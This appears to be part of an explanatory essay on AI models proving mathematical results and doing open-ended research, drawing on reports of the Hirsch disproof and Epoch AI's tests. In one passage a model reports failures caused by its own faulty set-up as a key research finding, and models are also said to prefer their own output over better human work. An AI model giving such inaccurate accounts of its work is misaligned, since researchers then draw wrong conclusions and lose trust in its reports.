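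Mathematicians had tried hard to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading two Polymath projects, which are online collaborations among mathematicians. The first, in 2010, tried to prove or disprove this conjecture, and the second, in 2015 and 2016, tackled the sunflower conjecture about families of sets. OpenAI's papers resolved both conjectures on the same day.

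Surprisal is a poor measure of such an achievement. According to Huiberts, some specialists expected the Hirsch conjecture to be true and others false, but most would not have bet either way. For someone who thought both answers equally likely, the news that it is false carries one bit of information. Huiberts had even expected AI to reach these problems eventually, but nobody had the proof.

A proof can be new even if each step is fairly predictable. Anyone who knows long multiplication can predict the next step, but nobody can guess the product of two 20-digit numbers at a glance. In principle, a theorem adds no information to the assumptions it follows from, just as the digits of π give no new information to a receiver who can calculate them. But people have limited time to work out consequences, so a model that has reached the last line of an argument can assign high probability to a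 result that surprises a mathematician who sees only the conclusion.

Training and search can then make an unlikely line of argument much easier to find:

1. **Rewards for correct answers.** As in the earlier theorem example, only a correct proof earns a reward, however unusual it is. Suppose only one approach to a problem works, and a model starts out using it once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.1, perfect training would raise that to about 2.2%. The model still has to find the approach at least once during training. For an open problem, it may instead rely on methods it learned from solved ones.
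2. **Many attempts.** If a proof has 500 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, a whole attempt succeeds only 0.66% of the time. But 700 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success.
3. **Checking.** Someone has to find the good attempt among the failures. The proof checker Lean tests every step of a formal proof mechanically. Huiberts had not read the Hirsch proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate.

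Losing variety still matters here, because 700 attempts that use the same mistaken idea are no better than one. If post-training makes the right idea ten times rarer, a search needs roughly ten times as many attempts to find it.

No one outside OpenAI knows how much each of these contributed to the Hirsch result. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how much computing time it used, what it asked the model to do, or how far its researchers steered the work. The checking step, however, is public. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the company's earlier results in mathematics and computer science, marks those with a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others could have issues.

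### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and one attempt per task, without human help. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and worst where they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results.

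In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-6 Astra planned promising research but, in a pilot experiment, set the limit on the length of the models' output too low. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The failures were surprising, but they came from the set-up and revealed nothing about the research question. A good researcher would have asked why they had happened before reporting them.

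In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models by the same standard. None met it, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so more attempts would not have helped much if the models had also chosen the best one.

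A numerical score isn't always enough either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. The models could run experiments and measure the results, and they used thousands of dollars of computing time, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This result covers only one technique, and a training experiment costs far more than checking a proof, so the models could try fewer ideas for the same money.

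*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes another trial, which gave agents much more freedom. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. So these models can often recognise a wrong result when they can test it, but that doesn't help them come up with original questions.

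### What a model can still erase

The mathematical results show that a system trained to predict text can produce an insight people lack, which refutes the broadest version of the critics' claim. The Epoch tests suggest that critics can still reasonably make a narrower claim that, when nothing outside the model tests its results, the model tends to stay with existing ideas and may not recognise the finding that matters.

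Editing a draft, like picking out key findings, depends on judging which details are important. If a model treats the walk to the clinic as background to a story about financial hardship, it may cut the nine kilometres and the injured knee, even if they were the reason the writer told the story. No experiment has yet tested whether models that pick out key findings badly also cut the wrong details from drafts.

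This kind of loss is also harder to repair than a missed discovery. A theorem follows from premises that anyone can look up, so if one model overlooks it, another model or a person can still find it. But nobody can work out from public knowledge how far an uncle walked before his knee gave out. If that detail was recorded only in the draft and the writer keeps only the polished version, readers can't recover it.
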